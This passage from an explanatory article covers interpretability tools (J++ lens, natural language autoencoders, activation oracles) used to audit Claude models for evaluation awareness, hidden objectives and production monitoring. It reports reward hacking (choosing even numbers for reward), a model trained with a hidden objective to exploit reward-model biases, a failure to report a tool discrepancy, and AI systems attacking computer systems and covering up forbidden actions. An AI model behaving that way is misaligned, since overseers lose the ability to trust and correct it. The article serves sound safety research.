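The averaging in the second step also causes trouble, because every position counts equally. Suppose that at 999 positions, a push along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 per unit, and at one position the calculation gives −2,000. The average is

(999 × 1 − 2,000) / 1,000 ≈ −1

so a single position has reversed the reading. Real positions can produce very noisy slopes, and Anthropic found that these corrupt the average.

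The *J++ lens*, which Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described in October 2026, groups similar activations at each layer into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readings. In the example, the bad position would fall into a cluster with a weight near zero, and the average would return to about 1. The lens also calculates the slopes using a less noisy method from an earlier variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor.

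Even without noise, equal weighting also makes the lens another frequency-weighted summary. If a direction leads to a certain word in only one position in a thousand, the average slope is a thousandth of the slope at that position. Clustering may not solve this, because the J++ lens still has a single map for each layer and so gives the same direction the same reading in every context. If unusual text fell into a discarded cluster, the lens might become worse at reading that text.

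### Descriptions trained to rebuild activations

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) isn't limited to single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

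E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to smaller errors.

This formula does not check whether the description is true. Suppose the model is reading about a Korean dynasty. The true description "Korean court history" might give an error of 0.30, while a description that wrongly names one of the dynasty's kings gives 0.25, because the name helps the reconstructor produce a more similar activation. Training would then favour the false description. The formula also does not penalise a false statement that has no effect on the reconstruction.

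The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs, they degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. The summaries are guesses, because Opus 4.5 saw a piece of text, not an activation, and had to say what a language model reading it must be "thinking about". The researchers admit that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persists throughout training. Because the verbaliser starts by imitating plausible guesses, it is likely to keep producing descriptions that sound plausible.

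A good reconstruction can also leave out what matters most. Squared error rewards NLAs, like SAEs, for describing high-variance features, and the finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance. In Sonnet 4.5, the part that the J-lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The two figures come from different models, but they show that an NLA could omit every concept the model is reasoning with and still score in that range.

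### How much of a description is true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as traits of a user that the text implies. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%. The tests show that the descriptions carry information about the activations. But a reader of the original text could have answered most of the questions, so the tests don't show that an NLA can find something hidden.

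The researchers also checked whether the two copies were using a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. The reconstructions therefore seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

Invented details are a more serious problem. A description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention, and a description of a rhyme about a carrot quoted an invented line about a white jacket. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about specific details, and most false statements were at least related to the subject. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference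 was too noisy to identify individual false statements. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

All of these checks concern statements about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. There is no comparably direct way to check a claim that Claude "suspects a trick". It is reasonable to assume that themes are more reliable than details in claims like this too, but the evidence for that is indirect.

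*Activation oracles* have a related weakness. An oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about an activation, using examples whose answers they know from the original conversation. An evaluator can ask it directly whether a model represents the concept of being tested, instead of hoping that a description mentions it. But the oracle may invent an answer based on the question. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' test scores by as much as 10%.

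Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to what an NLA mentions unprompted. They also tried using partly trained NLAs as a starting point for oracles. This worked better than no preparation, but training a model to reproduce the text just before an activation took less compute and was often about as good.

### "Aware" on 26% of coding problems

Anthropic used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). For each transcript, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if any description mentioned being in a test. In a test for destructive actions while coding, they counted 16% of transcripts as aware, though no suspicion of being tested appeared in the model's output. The rate was 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark,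 and less than 1% in real conversations.

The 26% doesn't mean that Claude was aware on a quarter of the problems, although Anthropic's summary comes close to putting it that way. If each description independently has a chance *q* of mentioning a test, the chance of at least one mention in 50 is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

which reaches 26% when *q* is only 0.6%. With 200 tokens per transcript, the same *q* would give 70%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their cut-off arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing one set of transcripts with another.

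The measure works fairly well for such comparisons. Steering Opus 4.6 towards a representation of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting test questions to resemble ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were within the noise.

It is less certain exactly what the measure detects. One description that counted as aware was "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise a format from its training data without representing that someone is testing it now, much as a person can recognise an exam question in a newspaper. Rewriting the question removes both the format and the evidence of a test, so the results of that experiment fit both interpretations. A better test would keep the format but make the request real, for example by using a real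 user's bug report that is laid out like a benchmark problem.

The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested less often than the model explicitly wrote about it. Sampling is part of the reason. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens miss it 61% of the time. But the NLA's descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens right next to the model's statement.

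### Corroborating a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and test them by other means. Several of their case studies come from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release:

| What the descriptions suggested | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model planned to rhyme with "rabbit" | Changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt both versions and steered with the difference | The new rhyme appeared about half the time |
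| An early version answered an English message in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker | Replaced "vodka" in the message with "champagne", then searched the training data | It still answered in Russian, and the data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers |
| The model reported its own sum, 491, and ignored a tool's wrong answer, 492 | Traced which SAE features influenced the answer | The model's earlier answer outweighed the tool's |
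| The model gave an even number, though asked for an odd one, because even numbers earned a reward | Changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered | Odd answers became more common than with a random push |

The Russian case is the most convincing because the faulty training data exist whether or not anyone trusts the NLA. The even-number experiment is a good test of meaning because editing a word about rewards affected the choice of number. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Claude's public interface.

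The tool case shows that a correct word can mislead. In a similar case from the same audit, the J-lens gave "hiding" before the wrong result had arrived and "secret" just after it. An evaluator might conclude that Claude planned to deceive the user, but the instructions presented the tool calls as private, which Gurnee and colleagues think explains "hiding". In the sum with 491, the NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The model still failed to report the discrepancy, which is a different fault from scheming.

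These successes are selected cases. They prove that NLAs can point to real causes, but they don't show how many equally fluent descriptions would have failed to do so.

### An auditing game with a known answer

A test with a known answer gives a better idea of the success rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was to exploit reward models. Its training data included invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. An AI auditor had to discover that the model's odd habits came from its knowledge of these biases.

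With an NLA and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. With other interpretability tools, including SAEs, it succeeded in less than 3%. The SAEs had units for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The researchers had trained both tools on general text, so the NLA could not have learned the idea from that text. But it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it inherited whatever that model had learned.

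This is an advantage over the SAEs, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though Anthropic had built the model to have something to find. NLAs also didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the odd habits. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, a plain text search was enough, and the NLA added nothing.

The choice of layer also mattered. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, and sometimes the Oxford study by name. Explanations from those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never the idea that connected them. An auditor who used only the later layer could have reported that the model had some strange preferences but no hidden objective.

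Checking more layers and tokens would reduce such misses, but an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it can scan far more text. An NLA could then describe the passages the lens flags, though this would still miss anything that doesn't trigger the lens.

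### Monitors in production

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

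Auditors read Claude's unspoken concepts partly because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models think. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also want to know why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

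Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
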